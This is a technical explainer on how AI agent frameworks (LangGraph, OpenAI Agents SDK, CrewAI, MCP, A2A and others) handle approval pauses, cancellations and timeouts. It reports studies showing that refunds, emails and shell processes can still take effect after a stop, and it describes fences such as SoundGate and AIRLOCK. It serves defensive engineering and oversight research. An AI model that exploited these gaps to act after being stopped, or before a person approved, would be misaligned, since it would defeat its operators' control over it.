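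On a new thread, a crash can leave no trace of the run. In `exit` mode LangGraph saves nothing until the run ends or pauses, and in `async` mode the first node can start before LangGraph has saved anything. A thread that crashed before its first save looks the same as one that never ran, so an empty thread doesn't prove that no refund went out. LangChain suggests recording each task in a separate database before starting the run. It also warns that checkpoints kept in memory, which some developers use for testing, disappear when the process restarts, whichever mode they use.

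Automatic retries can cause an action to run twice even without a pause or a crash. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes these retries, which run a failed node again. If one node sends the refund and then the email, and the email service returns an error, a retry may repeat the refund.

### Idempotency keys

When a pause, a crash or a retry makes a node run again, the node sends its payment request a second time, but a payment company that honours the request's idempotency key pays only once.

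The key has to be the same each time the node runs, so the node can't generate a random one just before it sends the request. The shop could combine the thread ID with the order number, or have an earlier node create the key so that it is already in a checkpoint.

The identifier of the model's tool call is another candidate. It distinguishes two intended refunds on the same order, and it stays the same if only the tool node runs again. But if the developer replays the run from before the model's turn, the model writes a new call with a new identifier, and the customer may get a second refund.

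The table below compares these remedies, assuming that someone resumes the run each time and that the payment company accepts repeated refunds that have different keys or no key.

| Where the refund is | Refunds after one pause | Refunds after one pause and one crash just after the money moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause, in the same node | 2 | 3 |
| After the pause, in the same node | 1 | 2 |
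| In its own node | 1 | 2 |
| In a task that works as intended | 1 | 2 |
| In any of these places, with an unchanging key | 1 | 1 |

Reusing the key prevents a second refund only if the payment company stores the key for as long as the run might wait, and LangGraph sets no limit on a pause. It also doesn't prevent the agent from repeating a refund that a colleague made by hand, because that request had a different key or none. After a long pause, the agent also needs to check whether the order has already been refunded.

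### Cancelling from outside the graph

The developer chooses where `interrupt()` pauses a run, but a user can press Stop at any time. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr described a stop function for the open-source LangGraph library that cancelled the Python code running the graph. When the user continued the conversation, some of the messages were missing. Someone explained in a forum reply that the interrupted node had never finished, so its output wasn't in any checkpoint. LangGraph would run that node again on resume.

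Since version 1.2, a program can ask LangGraph to *drain* a run. LangGraph then lets the current super-step finish, saves a checkpoint and starts no more nodes. LangChain intends this mainly for shutting down a server without losing work. If the shop's program drains the run at 3.6 seconds, the refund node waits for its confirmation and LangGraph records it, but the agent doesn't send the email. The outcome of the refund is then known, unlike after a sudden stop.

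Draining doesn't prevent the refund, even if the drain request comes at 3.1 seconds, before the harness has contacted the payment company. The developer can fix this by having the node check for a drain request just before it sends the refund. Draining can also take a long time, because a node that keeps failing uses up all its retries before the run stops. LangChain recommends combining draining with a time limit, after which the program forcibly cancels the work.

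LangChain's Agent Server, which runs LangGraph agents for applications, has its own cancel function with two options. The default, *interrupt*, is not the same as the `interrupt()` function. It stops the worker executing the run, whatever point it has reached, and keeps the saved records. The other option, *rollback*, also stops the worker but deletes what the run saved. Suppose the user cancels at 4.1 seconds, when the refund has gone through but the node is still waiting for confirmation.

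| | After cancelling with interrupt | After cancelling with rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Kept, with the status `interrupted` | Deleted |
| The run's checkpoints | Kept | Deleted |
| State of the thread | As it was after the last completed step | As it was before the run started |
| Resuming the run | Possible, but may send the refund again | Impossible |
| The $80 | With the customer | With the customer |

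LangChain recommends rollback for discarding a run "and its effects", but the effects it lists are all in LangGraph's own storage. Rollback restores the thread but can't reverse a refund, recall an email or recover a deleted file. It also deletes the record of the tool call, so a shop that uses rollback should keep a separate log of its payment requests.

By default, the server replies to a cancellation request as soon as it accepts it, when the run may still be active. In the examples from LangChain's *How to cancel a run*, the status is still `pending` or `running` right after the cancellation and becomes `interrupted` only once the run has stopped. A developer can make the request wait until the run has stopped. Even then, a refund request that the run already sent may still be in progress at the payment company.

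The server can also cancel a run when the client disconnects, if the developer turns this on. An operator can cancel every active run in a deployment with one request. This is useful if many agents start misbehaving at once, but it also stops runs that are working properly, any of which may be in the middle of a tool call.

### New messages during a run

Users often send a second message before the agent has finished with the first, which LangChain calls *double texting*. LangChain offers four policies for handling this on its server, but not in the open-source library. Suppose the customer asks for a refund and then, at 3.6 seconds, writes "Actually, send a replacement instead," when the refund request is already on its way to the payment company.

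| Policy | What happens to the first run | What happens to the new message |
|---|---|---|
| Enqueue (default) | It finishes, including the refund and the email | The agent reads it afterwards |
| Reject | It finishes, including the refund and the email | The server returns an error, and the agent never reads it |
| Interrupt | It stops, and the server keeps its progress | The agent continues from the saved progress with the new message |
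| Rollback | It stops, and the server discards its progress and the original request | The agent treats it as a new task |

None of these policies reverses the refund. With enqueue, the agent has a record of the refund when it reads the new message, so it can tell the customer that the money has already been sent. With interrupt, the conversation may contain a refund call with no result, which LangChain says the developer may have to handle or remove.

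Rollback causes the most confusion here. The agent receives a request to send a replacement "instead", but no record of what the replacement is instead of. If it identifies the order and sends one, the customer may end up with both the replacement and the $80.

Enqueue is a reasonable default for follow-up questions but a poor way to handle a typed "stop". As with OpenClaw's old queue, the message waits until the agent has finished the work the user wanted to prevent. An application that uses enqueue therefore needs a separate stop button connected to the server's cancel function.

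## Six frameworks tested: what still happens after a stop

Other frameworks have similar controls for approving, pausing and cancelling an agent's work. In July 2026, Sajjad Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks for the study *Stop Means Stop*. In all six, at least one kind of effect still took place after a stop.

### What Khan expected of a stop

Khan judged the frameworks against four rules. They cover effects such as payments and emails, but not computation:

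1. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, no effect that depends on that approval takes place.
2. If the person rejects an action, it never takes place.
3. An action takes place only once, even if the run resumes and repeats a step.
4. Once the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further effect of that run takes place.

The frameworks don't promise all of this. Khan inferred the rules from the controls' names and documentation, arguing that a developer who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait. That is hard to dispute, but the rule about cancelling is more debatable, because a lot of software treats a cancellation as a request that running code may ignore. LangChain also states that a resumed node starts again from its first line. Khan calls the failures mismatches between what a control implies and what it does, and leaves each framework's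 developers to decide which are bugs.

In the main tests, short programs started a run, then paused it, cancelled it or let it time out, and recorded whether a harmless stand-in for a real effect still appeared. These tests didn't use a language model. The results were the same in at least three separate environments. The versions tested included LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript counterpart LangGraph.js 1.4.7, Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 and CrewAI 1.15.1.

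In the table, "yes" means that the failure occurred. A dash means that the test didn't apply or that Khan didn't run it.

| Failure | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| An action repeats after a pause | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | – |
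| A tool on a worker thread acts after a cancellation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An asynchronous tool acts after a cancellation | No | Yes | – | No | No | – |
| A tool acts after the caller sees a timeout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but see below |

CrewAI has no approval pause to test, because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions after a pause because they run the node again. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and reuse it.

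### Async functions, threads and promises

Whether a cancellation stops a Python tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. An *asynchronous* function gives up control at points marked `await`, for example while it waits for a reply from a server. Cancelling it raises an exception at that point, so the rest of the function doesn't run.

An ordinary function has no such points. A framework often runs it on a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution within the same program, so that it doesn't hold up everything else. Python has no safe way to force a thread to end, so the framework can only stop waiting for it. In simplified code:

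```python
async def refund_async():
    await check_order(1042)   # cancelling raises an exception here
    await send_refund(1042)   # this line never runs

def refund_sync():            # runs on a worker thread
    check_order(1042)         # cancelling doesn't interrupt this
    send_refund(1042)         # this line still runs
```

Suppose the user presses Stop while the tool is checking the order. With either version, the application can immediately report the run as cancelled, but with the second, the customer still receives $80 afterwards. The two tools look almost identical to the model and the user, and even the developer may not know which kind a library provides.

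The asynchronous version passed Khan's test because the cancellation came before the effect. It would not help at 3.6 seconds in the refund timeline, when the payment company already has the request.

JavaScript tools fail differently. The language has no built-in way to cancel a *promise*, an object that represents a result that will arrive later. Instead, a developer can pass an `AbortSignal`, an object that notifies code of a request to stop. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the signal and reported the run as aborted, but the tool still ran its remaining steps and produced its effect.

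In either language, a tool can check for a stop just before it sends the refund, but every tool needs its own check.

### Stopping at once or after the turn

The OpenAI Agents SDK lets a developer choose when a streamed run stops. The default mode, `immediate`, cancels the run's current work. The other mode, `after_turn`, lets the model finish its response, executes any tool calls it requested, saves the results and stops before the next turn.

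For the shop's agent, the choice has these consequences:

| When the user presses Stop | `immediate` | `after_turn` |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds: the model is writing the refund call | No refund | The model finishes the call and the refund goes out |
| 3.1 seconds: the call is complete, but the tool hasn't started | No refund | The refund goes out |
| 3.6 seconds: the payment company has the request | The refund goes through, but its result may be missing | The refund goes through and the harness records it |

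Like draining a LangGraph run, `after_turn` keeps the conversation record complete but lets the action finish. It suits a user who wants to redirect the agent after the refund, but it is the wrong choice for a button that people press to prevent a refund.

The `immediate` mode has the thread problem too. The SDK runs ordinary Python functions on worker threads by default, and Khan found that one of these functions still produced its effect after a cancellation. So if the refund tool is an ordinary function that checks the order first, pressing Stop during that check may not prevent the refund.

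### Time limits

A timeout is an automatic stop, and it can leave a tool running for the same reasons. The versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework that Khan tested had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. In both frameworks, the tool still took effect after the caller saw the timeout.

CrewAI has its own time limit, but in Khan's test it reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect. This doesn't count as a late effect, because the effect occurred before the caller saw the timeout. But the caller had to wait past the deadline, and the limit didn't prevent the effect.

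The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem by rejecting some configurations. It cancels asynchronous tools when their time runs out, and if a developer sets a time limit on a synchronous function, it raises an error when the program creates the tool. This is less convenient, but the developer learns about the restriction before an agent handles real money.

Sometimes a time limit has no effect. In a single report, *Local agent shell tool call hangs indefinitely*, a user of Cursor's toolkit for coding agents said that a shell command occasionally stayed in the "running" state forever, despite a declared limit of 30 seconds. The model produced nothing more because it was waiting for the tool's result.

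Microsoft has since added a way to interrupt code that an agent runs in Hyperlight, an isolated environment. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes, version 1.26 interrupts this code when someone cancels it or, by default, after 30 seconds. It can't interrupt *host callbacks*, which are functions outside the environment that the code calls. If the code requests a refund through one of these functions, that function needs its own time limit.

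### Commands that outlive the shell

Coding agents often run shell commands, which may start other programs. A command to test a website, for example, might start a web server and a browser. If the harness ends only the shell, those programs can keep running and using up memory or changing files.

In *KillOnDrop*, Overstreet fixed a related fault in an agent tool written in Rust. Cancelling the tool's task discarded the code that was waiting for the command, but left the command's processes running. The fix sends a termination signal to the whole *process group*, a set of processes that the operating system can signal together.

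A harness's developers also have to decide how forcefully it should end running processes. OpenClaw used to kill process groups immediately, which gave programs no chance to finish writing files, close connections or end programs they had started. *fix(process): graceful process tree termination with SIGTERM before SIGKILL* (Sauer and James, 2026) changed this. On Unix systems, OpenClaw now sends the group a termination signal, waits three seconds by default and then kills any processes still running.

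This protects half-written files, but it also lets a harmful command run longer. A script that ignores the request can keep deleting email for three seconds. A harness could wait less time when the user has pressed Stop than when a command has reached its time limit.

In stateless mode, Microsoft Agent Framework starts a fresh shell for each command. Releasebot reports that version 1.25 added a step that ends the shell's process group when a command times out in this mode. The documentation for *agent-framework-tools 1.0.0b261112* warns that the shell tool is still not a sandbox, because its commands run with the agent's permissions.

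AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) suggests a simple test for these failures. The tester delays a simulated database write by three seconds, cancels the run after one second, and then watches the database and the list of running processes for four more seconds. The test passes only if nothing reaches the database and all the processes end, regardless of what the cancel request returns.

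The reply to a cancel request is weak evidence for another reason. A record of sending a stop doesn't establish that every part of a system received or applied it, as Abak (2026) points out in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A missing acknowledgement doesn't show that the stop failed to arrive, either.

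### An approval that holds only one branch

Khan ranks an approval failure as the most serious because it can let an irreversible action happen before anyone has approved it. Suppose the shop's agent runs two branches in parallel. One asks a manager "Refund $80 and tell the customer?" and pauses, while the other sends the email. The pause stops only the branch that asked the question, so the customer could receive an email announcing a refund that the manager then rejects.

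All five frameworks with an approval pause behaved this way. A quick answer from the manager wouldn't stop the email, which goes out before the framework returns control to the program that receives the answer. In one LangGraph demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran in all 20 trials at each length.

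Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions an approval holds back. Each had three to eight nodes, including one approval node and one to three nodes with effects.

| Position of the effect | Effects that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| In a parallel branch, in the same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| In a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, in the same branch | 0 of 363 |

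LangGraph finishes the other nodes in the current step, which it calls a super-step, and then pauses the whole run. The approval can therefore stop a refund that comes after it, but not an action that runs in the same step.

Some parallel work should continue during a pause. For example, a branch that looks up the delivery date does no harm while a manager considers a refund. The failure matters when a developer expects one approval to cover several actions, or assumes that a paused run is doing nothing. The developer can avoid it by placing the approval before every action that must wait for it.

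Changing this in the framework itself involves a trade-off. Khan argues that if branches can act independently and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework has three options. It can make the other branches wait before they act, which gives up some parallelism. It can let them act, which causes the failure. Or it can let them compute freely but check each effect before it happens, which requires a component that knows about the pause and controls every effect.

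### How often models trigger the failure

These tests used workflows written or generated in advance. In many agents, however, the model decides which actions to request together. Khan therefore measured how often models requested a consequential action, such as a transfer, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each one 100 times per model. GPT-4o paired the two requests in 14% of the runs in which it requested the consequential action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

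The rates varied greatly by task. GPT-4o combined the requests in 75 of 100 runs of one cleanup task but never did so in a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34 runs.

They also depended on how Khan reached the model. Through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined the requests. Through another provider, it combined them in 57 of the 63 cleanup runs in which it requested the consequential action. Khan found that Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek didn't combine even two harmless lookups through OpenRouter, so their low rates there weren't evidence of caution.

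Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them the three tasks most likely to cause the failure.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which the action took place during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| All four | 1,200 | 215 |

Whenever a model combined the requests, the consequential action ran during the pause. But that was largely because the workflow put the approval in one branch and the consequential action in another. Tests with random workflows had already shown that LangGraph lets such an action run. The 215 failures confirm that a real model's requests can trigger this, but they don't show that an approval placed directly before a refund would fail. Khan acknowledges that the model's tendency to combine requests is the uncertain part.

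When Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs with other frameworks, the action took place during the pause in 121 of 300 runs with LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 with LangGraph.js.

Models behaved more cautiously on tasks that Khan hadn't written. In the τ-bench benchmark, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made one change at a time. Across 431 turns with tool calls, 71 groups of requests included an action that would need approval, and none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 groups, while Claude never did.

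The frameworks don't enforce this habit, and a different task can change it. Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each involved two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, and the model requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these operations because they allowed parallel actions, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is in real use. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may divide their work differently.

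Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Five were about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellations. None described an action taking place while a person was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, but without such a report we can't tell whether it has caused harm outside tests. The study excluded agent platforms that companies host themselves, because Khan couldn't run their software locally.

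### Temporal: no repeated refund, but late effects

A developer might try to avoid these failures by using Temporal, the system for long-running programs that LangGraph's developers decided against. Khan tested Temporal separately from the six frameworks.

Temporal records the result of each *activity*, a function that does work such as sending a payment. If the program restarts, Temporal runs the surrounding code again but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating completed activities. Khan ran an activity that performed an effect before an approval, shut down the program and resumed it on a fresh worker. The effect happened only once.

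This fixes only the repeated refund that follows a pause. Khan had turned off automatic retries to keep them from affecting the results, so the test doesn't cover the case where a refund goes through but its confirmation never reaches Temporal. If a developer allows retries, that refund still needs an idempotency key.

The other failures remained. An action in a parallel branch ran while the program was waiting for approval. When Khan cancelled an activity that was blocking a worker thread, the activity still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. An activity that ran past its deadline also took effect late.

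Temporal can deliver a cancellation to a running activity if the activity sends *heartbeats*, regular messages reporting that it is still working. In Khan's test, an activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped before its effect occurred. Temporal's documentation states this requirement and doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken expectations.

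### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's proposed solution is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. Before the shop's tool sends a refund, it gives SoundGate the run's identifier, a key for the refund and an indication of whether it needs approval. SoundGate makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
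3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses the action.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action and the tool goes ahead.

The first check is a *fence*, which blocks effects from a stopped run. It solves much of the worker-thread problem without interrupting the thread. If the user cancels while `refund_sync` is checking the order, the function continues, but SoundGate blocks the refund when the function tries to send it. The fourth check solves the parallel-approval problem by making each action that needs approval wait, wherever it is in the workflow. Harmless lookups don't go through SoundGate and can continue.

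Khan acknowledges that SoundGate can't stop an action it has already released, so even a tool that uses this fence can have a late effect. In the refund timeline, SoundGate would release the refund at about 3.2 seconds. If the user cancelled at 3.6 seconds, the refund would still go through at 3.9. The gate does shorten the period in which a stop comes too late. Without it, that period can include everything a tool does before sending the request.

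The duplicate check can also block a refund that the customer never received. If SoundGate releases the refund and the tool crashes before sending it, SoundGate rejects the second attempt as a duplicate when the run resumes. A payment company's idempotency key handles this better because the tool can safely repeat the request. A shop could use both, but it would need a way to look up the refund and authorize another attempt after a crash.

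When SoundGate refuses a duplicate, it instructs the tool not to perform the action. The first attempt may have succeeded, though, so a harness that reports "not performed" could mislead the model.

Like idempotency keys, SoundGate's keys have to stay the same when a step repeats. Khan's tests used keys such as `refund:` followed by the order number. A key like that would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order unless the developer gave the second refund a different key.

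With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect before a decision. Khan also connected it to all six frameworks, and it prevented the failures that had occurred in each. Formal verification and randomized tests found two errors in early versions of its decision rules, including one that could have released the same action twice.

In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, which lasted 30–40 seconds, SoundGate delayed each write by a median of 1.1 milliseconds. It released all 20 legitimate writes. The agent scored worse with the gate in five episodes and better in three. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, but 20 episodes are too few to detect a small loss of performance.

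When SoundGate kept a log on disk so that its decisions would survive a crash, the median delay was longer, at about 7–11 milliseconds. If SoundGate is unavailable, tools must not act, so an outage also stops legitimate refunds.

### The tool that someone forgets

SoundGate works only if every effect passes through it. Connecting a tool to it takes 22 lines of Python, but a company first has to find every tool that can change something. If the shop's developer connects the refund tool and forgets the email tool, emails will still go out after a cancellation.

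Khan proposes having the operating system enforce the rule. On Linux, the developer can block every network connection from a tool's process except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the internet. Tools that write to shared files or communicate with other programs on the same computer need additional restrictions. Khan's tests used harmless local effects, so they don't show how a restricted refund tool would reach a real payment company.

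Another design puts the check and the action in the same component. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for groups of agents in which no agent holds the credentials for a device or outside service. Instead, a gateway on each computer performs the actions. The gateway checks each registered action again just before committing it, using a lock that incoming stop commands must also acquire, so a stop and an action can't proceed at the same time on that computer.

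AIRLOCK also records which agents have read one another's output, so it can stop only the affected work. In one smart-home test, a planning agent produced a faulty schedule and an assistant began using it to control a lamp. Without any stop, 13 faulty lamp commands went out after the alert. Stopping the planning agent's output at that point didn't prevent any of them, because the assistant had already read the schedule. AIRLOCK blocked all 13 and let an unrelated automation agent send its usual ten commands.

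In the main tests, one in a hundred stop commands to the busiest computer still took about 2.3 seconds or longer to arrive. A stop command can't block an action that went out before it arrived. Like SoundGate, AIRLOCK also depends on agents sending their actions through the gateway.

### Fixes since the tests

The frameworks' developers have fixed some related problems. By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had closed several bugs involving parallel approvals, but their request for a general solution was still open.

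Khan had also reported a bug in LangGraph's `sync` mode, which is supposed to save a step's results before the next step starts. LangGraph didn't control the order in which it saved a completed node's results and the next checkpoint. If the program crashed while saving, the node ran again and repeated its effects, but only on some machines. Other developers reproduced the problem, and people had proposed three fixes by the time of the study. Until the bug is fixed, a shop that uses `sync` still needs idempotency keys for refunds in nodes that have already finished.

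Microsoft has released many versions of Agent Framework since the one Khan tested. Releasebot lists a fix in version 1.22 to "preserve concurrent workflow steps across pauses", but it's unclear from the entry whether parallel actions now wait for an approval. The notes for versions 1.20 to 1.26, released in October and November, describe no other possible fix for this failure.

A developer can check an installed version by running an approval step alongside a harmless test action, such as adding a line to a log, and rejecting the approval. If the line still appears, the real action needs its own approval.

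## MCP and A2A: cancelling work on someone else's system

A shop can put a fence in front of its own refund tool, but it can only ask a service run by another company to stop. Two open standards define how an agent makes this request. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) connects agents to tools, and *Agent2Agent* (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Under both, the other side may be unable to carry out the request.

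### Cancelling an ordinary MCP request

In MCP, the harness acts as the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. To call a tool, the client sends a request with an ID and waits for the result. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, gives two ways to cancel. If the server is on the web, the client closes the stream through which it was going to receive the result. If the two programs communicate through standard input and output on one computer, there is no separate stream to close, so the client sends a message that names the request:

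```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {"requestId": "7", "reason": "The user pressed Stop"}
}
```

A web server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation, but MCP only recommends that it then stop processing the request, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore a cancellation message if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. It sends no acknowledgement, so the client can't tell whether the work stopped.

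A client can also cancel while a result is on its way back. At 4.1 seconds in the refund timeline, the money has moved and the server has sent the confirmation. If the client cancels then, the server may ignore the cancellation because it has finished, and MCP advises the client to ignore the confirmation because it has cancelled. The shop then loses its evidence of the refund even though both programs followed the rules. The client isn't required to ignore the confirmation, so a harness that handles money can at least log a late result. On the web, the harness can't do this because it has closed the stream.

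The MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation* describes cooperative cancellation in an official toolkit for building servers. A tool that never checks for a stop runs to the end, and the server then suppresses the tool's response. A refund tool written this way would pay the customer but send the shop no response.

On the web, as with vLLM, a closed stream doesn't show the server why the client disconnected. Clients used to be able to reconnect and resume a broken stream, but the July revision removed this, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. A client that loses its connection now has to resend the request under a new ID. Because the ID changes, it can't serve as an idempotency key, so a refund tool, for example, needs a separate key among its arguments to avoid issuing the same refund twice.

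### Cancelling a long-running MCP task

Some tool calls take minutes or hours, which is too long to hold a connection open. For these, a server can reply with a *task*, a saved record of the work that the client looks up by its ID. The client then checks the task's status every few seconds. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which defines this optional extension, lets the server decide for each call whether to create a task.

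Closing the connection doesn't cancel a task. The client has to send a `tasks/cancel` request with the task's ID, and it must not use the cancellation message meant for ordinary requests. OpenAI's synchronous and background responses differ in the same way, but the developer chooses between them. An MCP client that supports tasks may receive either an ordinary result or a task, so its stop button has to handle both. If the user presses Stop after the server has created the task but before the ID arrives, the client has no ID to put in the cancel request.

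The server must acknowledge a valid `tasks/cancel` request with an empty result. It doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may stay in progress after the acknowledgement. Unlike an ordinary request, though, a task has a status that the client can check later. Three of the possible statuses are final:

| Final status | Definition | What it leaves open about a refund |
|---|---|---|
| `completed` | The tool returned a result | The result may itself report an error, so the refund may have failed |
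| `failed` | An error in the protocol ended the request, or the record outlived its time limit | The refund may have gone through |
| `cancelled` | The server cancelled the request before it completed | The tool may have had some effect before it stopped |

A task can still end in any of the three final states after the client asks to cancel it. If the refund finishes before the cancellation takes effect, the task ends as `completed` and the client can still fetch the confirmation. A task is therefore safer than an ordinary request when a cancellation and a result cross in transit, provided the client keeps checking the task's status.

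MCP lets a client delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This saves effort when the task is a database search whose answer nobody wants anymore, but it's a bad idea when the task is a refund. The July revision also removed the method for listing tasks, so a client that has deleted a task's ID can't look it up on the server.

### Cancelling a task delegated through A2A

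With A2A, the shop's agent might hand the whole complaint to a payment company's agent and let that agent decide how to resolve it. Google introduced the standard in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organizations supported it by April 2026.

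The shop sees less of a remote agent's work than it would of a tool's. It receives a task ID, messages and status updates, but the agent doesn't have to reveal its plans or tools. The shop may not know whether the agent has contacted a bank or passed part of the job to a third agent.

To cancel, the shop's agent sends a Cancel Task request with the task's ID. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the remote server to attempt the cancellation and return the task's updated state, but "success is not guaranteed". A task has four final states: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. It can also pause for the caller's input or for authentication.

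If the task finishes just before the cancellation arrives, the specification provides an error, `TaskNotCancelableError`. The *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* command from Redpanda, a data software company, instead prints the final state unchanged. A harness should handle either reply and then look up the task, because the error may mean that the refund has already succeeded.

A caller that gets no reply to a cancellation request can safely send it again. If the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record, the second request may return a "task not found" error. The A2A Protocol uses the same error for a task that never existed or that the caller isn't allowed to see, so the error is weak evidence that anything stopped.

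The shop's agent will also find it hard to learn about a late refund after an A2A task has ended. The task accepts no more messages, so the agent has to start a new one to ask what happened to the money. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, callers should expect no further updates after a supported cancellation. Each cancellation covers one task, so it does not reach other agents that have already read that task's output, as Zhan and colleagues point out.

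The table compares the rules for cancelling.

| | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the caller cancels | Closes the stream, or sends a message on a local connection | Sends `tasks/cancel` | Sends Cancel Task |
| Reply to a valid request | None | An empty acknowledgement | The task's state, or an error |
| Must the work stop? | No | No | No |
| If the work finishes first | The caller should ignore the result | The caller can fetch the result | The caller can look up the finished task |

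### A refund that is already in a queue

An acknowledgement shows that some part of the remote service received the cancellation, but the part that answers requests is often separate from the part that does the work. Suppose the shop's refund tool is an MCP server at another company. The server puts refunds in a queue, and a second program, the payment worker, sends them.

| Seconds (illustrative) | What happens | Task status | Where the $80 is |
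|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server queues the refund and returns a task ID | `working` | With the shop |
| 5.0 | The user presses Stop, and the harness sends `tasks/cancel` | `working` | With the shop |
| 5.1 | The server acknowledges the cancellation | `working` | With the shop |
| 30 | The payment worker takes the refund from the queue and sends it | `completed` | With the customer |

The server has followed MCP's rules throughout. If a harness shows "Cancelled" at 5.1 seconds, that status will be wrong 25 seconds later, and the service can't correct it if the harness has deleted the task ID.

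A badly built server could cause a more lasting error by marking the task `cancelled` at 5.1 seconds without removing the refund from the queue. The Model Context Protocol doesn't let a task leave a final state, so the record would still read `cancelled` after the customer had been paid. Checking the status again wouldn't reveal the error, so the shop would have to check whether the payment had gone out.

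Even several confirmations together may not show that the remote work has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the local process has exited. All three observations are accurate, but a remote queue had already accepted a message before these events, and a worker can still act on it without checking the token again.

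### Zhu and Wang's test

Zhu and Wang tested what it takes to block an effect that a worker has already scheduled. They compared cancellation with two stronger measures, a *cut* and a *fence*. The cut retires the permission behind the run, so nobody can issue new permissions based on it. The fence makes the receiving system refuse effects that rely on the retired permission.

Each test followed the same order of events to make the comparison fair. A worker process first reported that it had scheduled the effect. The controller then sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it before presenting the effect to the receiving system. If the effect arrived before the acknowledgement, the execution counted as a failed test.

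| Measures taken | Executions | The scheduled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart from saved records | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a process that had loaded the records before the cut | 1 | Refused |

The cut failed because the scheduled effect already had its permission. Retiring that permission stopped anyone from extending it, but the receiving system kept accepting it until the fence was in place. In the last two executions, the fence remained in place after a restart, and a process with outdated records couldn't bypass it.

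These seven executions came from a controlled suite of 17 cases that ran on local software and contacted no live service. The effects were harmless records, and no money moved. Zhu and Wang also programmed the worker to acknowledge the cancellation and then carry on, so it was certain to attempt the late effects. The test shows that the fence caused the refusals, but it does not measure how often real MCP or A2A services behave like this worker.

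### Stopped, not stopped or impossible to tell

Zhu and Wang propose that a system report one of three verdicts after a stop. They call them *Quiescent*, *Not-Quiescent* and *Indeterminate*.

| Verdict | Evidence required | In the queued refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every receiving system has a fence, and the records account for all earlier work | The service has a fence and has removed the refund from its queue |
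| Not stopped | Something shows that work can still take effect | The refund is still in the queue, and the payment worker has no fence |
| Cannot be determined | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The service has acknowledged the cancellation but gives no information about its queue |

A run can be judged "stopped" even if it had effects. In one of the 17 cases, the receiving system accepted one effect before the cut and another between the cut and the fence. The verdict was still "stopped" because the system produced a receipt for each. For the shop, this would mean a report that the run can cause no more payments, along with a record of the $80 already paid.

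Waiting can't change a verdict of "cannot be determined" or "not stopped" to "stopped". If a service hasn't answered after an hour, the verdict is still "cannot be determined". If one service hasn't answered and another still has a live refund, the verdict is "not stopped", because one live refund is enough for that verdict.

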